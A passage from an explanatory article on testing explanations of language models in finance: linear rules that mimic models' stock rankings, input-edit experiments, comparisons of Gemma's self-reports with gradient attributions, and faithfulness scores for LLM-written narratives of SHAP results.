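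For each model, the researchers fitted a linear rule to predict the model's ranking from the nine inputs, using 60 months of data on the SSE 50, an index of large companies in Shanghai. They then froze the rule's weights. Over the next 72 months, the rules' rankings had average correlations of 0.923 to 0.984 with the models' own. A plain average of the nine inputs already gave 0.827 to 0.947, so most of this agreement required little fitting.

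A rule can reproduce the model's rankings without responding to changes as the model does, so Wu and colleagues also edited the inputs. In one test, they set every share's momentum to 0.5, the middle of the range. They did the same for three measures of valuation, and separately for three measures of risk and trading. In a more controlled test, they took eight shares a month and moved one input, either twelve-month momentum or the ratio of book value to price, up or down by 0.2.

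They compared the rule's prediction with a prediction that no rank would change. If $a$ is the actual change in a share's rank and $p$ is the predicted change, the gain is the average of

$$a^2 - (a-p)^2$$

If a share's rank falls by 0.10 and the rule predicts a fall of 0.06, the gain is 0.0100 − 0.0016 = 0.0084. The table gives the average gains multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Both momentum inputs set to 0.5 | Three valuation inputs set to 0.5 | One momentum input moved by 0.2 | One valuation input moved by 0.2 |
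|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.2 | 52.8 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.1 | 56.0 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 46.4 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4 | 29.0 | 1.25 | 0.17 |

All these gains are statistically significant, as are the smaller ones for risk and trading. Momentum therefore affects all four models' rankings, and a simple rule partly predicts how. In the controlled test, the ranks of the edited shares moved with the input by an average of 3.8 to 8.3 percentile points.

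The table can't be used to rank momentum against valuation because, as Wu and colleagues point out, setting three valuation inputs to 0.5 is a bigger edit than setting two momentum inputs to 0.5. Even in the controlled test, the gain depends on both how strongly a model responds and how well the rule predicts that response, so a large response in an unpredictable direction would produce no gain.

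The rules were also poor at predicting which shares would enter or leave the top fifth of the ranking, which a fund that buys the top fifth would need to know. The overlap between the predicted and actual changes was at most 0.125, where 1 means identical lists.

Wu and colleagues fitted these rules from outside the model, but a researcher could also test a self-report this way by asking the model for its nine weights, keeping them fixed, and measuring how well they predict its response to edits. If the weights predicted the response less accurately than assuming no change, the self-report would be a poor account of the model's behaviour, whatever an internal attribution showed.

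The audit provides much clearer evidence about technical information than the "Technical Analysis" concept in the February 2026 Brain Scan, whose labels referred to forms and articles. But the models received momentum as a labelled number, so the result doesn't show that Gemma looks for price trends when it reads the news.

### From edited text to internal concepts

Editing the input measures the effect of a piece of information through every path in the network, but it does not identify the features that carry that effect.

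Suppose an article reports that a central bank raised interest rates and that a rating agency downgraded some corporate bonds. Gemma forecasts a higher AAA bond rate, with a score of 1.1. Its self-report gives most weight to Monetary Policy, but the gradient shares give most to Fixed Income. Changing the rate rise to a cut lowers the score to −0.4, whereas changing the downgrade to an upgrade lowers it only to 0.9.

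The edits support Gemma's report about which news mattered. But the gradient shares could also be right, because news of the rate rise might activate features assigned to Fixed Income and affect the answer through them. A researcher could check this by copying the Fixed Income activations from the edited article into the original, an internal intervention like those described earlier. If the score fell most of the way to −0.4, the two accounts would be compatible, because Gemma's report describes the news and the gradient shares describe the features that responded to it.

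An edit with no effect is as hard to interpret as an ablation with no effect, because the article may give the same information elsewhere. Editing the article also cannot reveal a feature that responds only to the instructions, even if that feature raises every forecast.

Realistic edits often change more than one concept. An article edited to report a rate cut reads oddly if it still says that borrowers face higher costs, but correcting that sentence changes a second concept. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts together. This would often be necessary in financial news, where rates, inflation and bond prices tend to appear in the same story.

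### Explanations written from attributions

Another approach, described in *Sparse Reasoning Chains*, is to extract SAE concepts from a model as it assesses financial risk in earnings calls, then have a language model turn them into a narrative. The paper reports that these narratives were more faithful than the model's own explanations and more coherent than purely mechanistic ones. The faithfulness comparison would be informative if the test changed the model's inputs or activations, but a test that only compared the text with the extracted concepts would favor narratives written from those concepts.

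*Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses an explicit score of this second kind. XGBoost, a model made of decision trees, predicts monthly returns from 30 characteristics of each share. SHAP measures the importance of each characteristic, and the language model Qwen3-32B describes how these importances changed over six months. The faithfulness score is the proportion of the description's factual claims that match a database of the evidence.

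The score was 0.696 when Qwen3 had to work out the changes from raw figures. It rose to 0.903 when a program supplied the changes and trends, and to 0.996 when the program also listed which characteristics had overtaken others. That last version left Qwen3 little to work out, and a template that copied the evidence into fixed sentences could have scored 1.

When Kim and colleagues added comparisons with similar past periods to their explanations, the average rating from ten non-experts rose from 3.16 to 3.62 out of 5, while the faithfulness score fell slightly, to 0.989. The sample was small, with two cases per person, but the result suggests that a change can make an explanation more useful to readers and also less accurate.

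A score of 0.996 means that the text almost always agrees with the database. SHAP determines whether the database describes XGBoost correctly, and Qwen3 plays no part in making the forecast. By the same measure, a narrative about the Brain Scan's charts would score well for accurately reporting that Fixed Income led the AAA forecast, even if the features behind that label had nothing to do with bonds.
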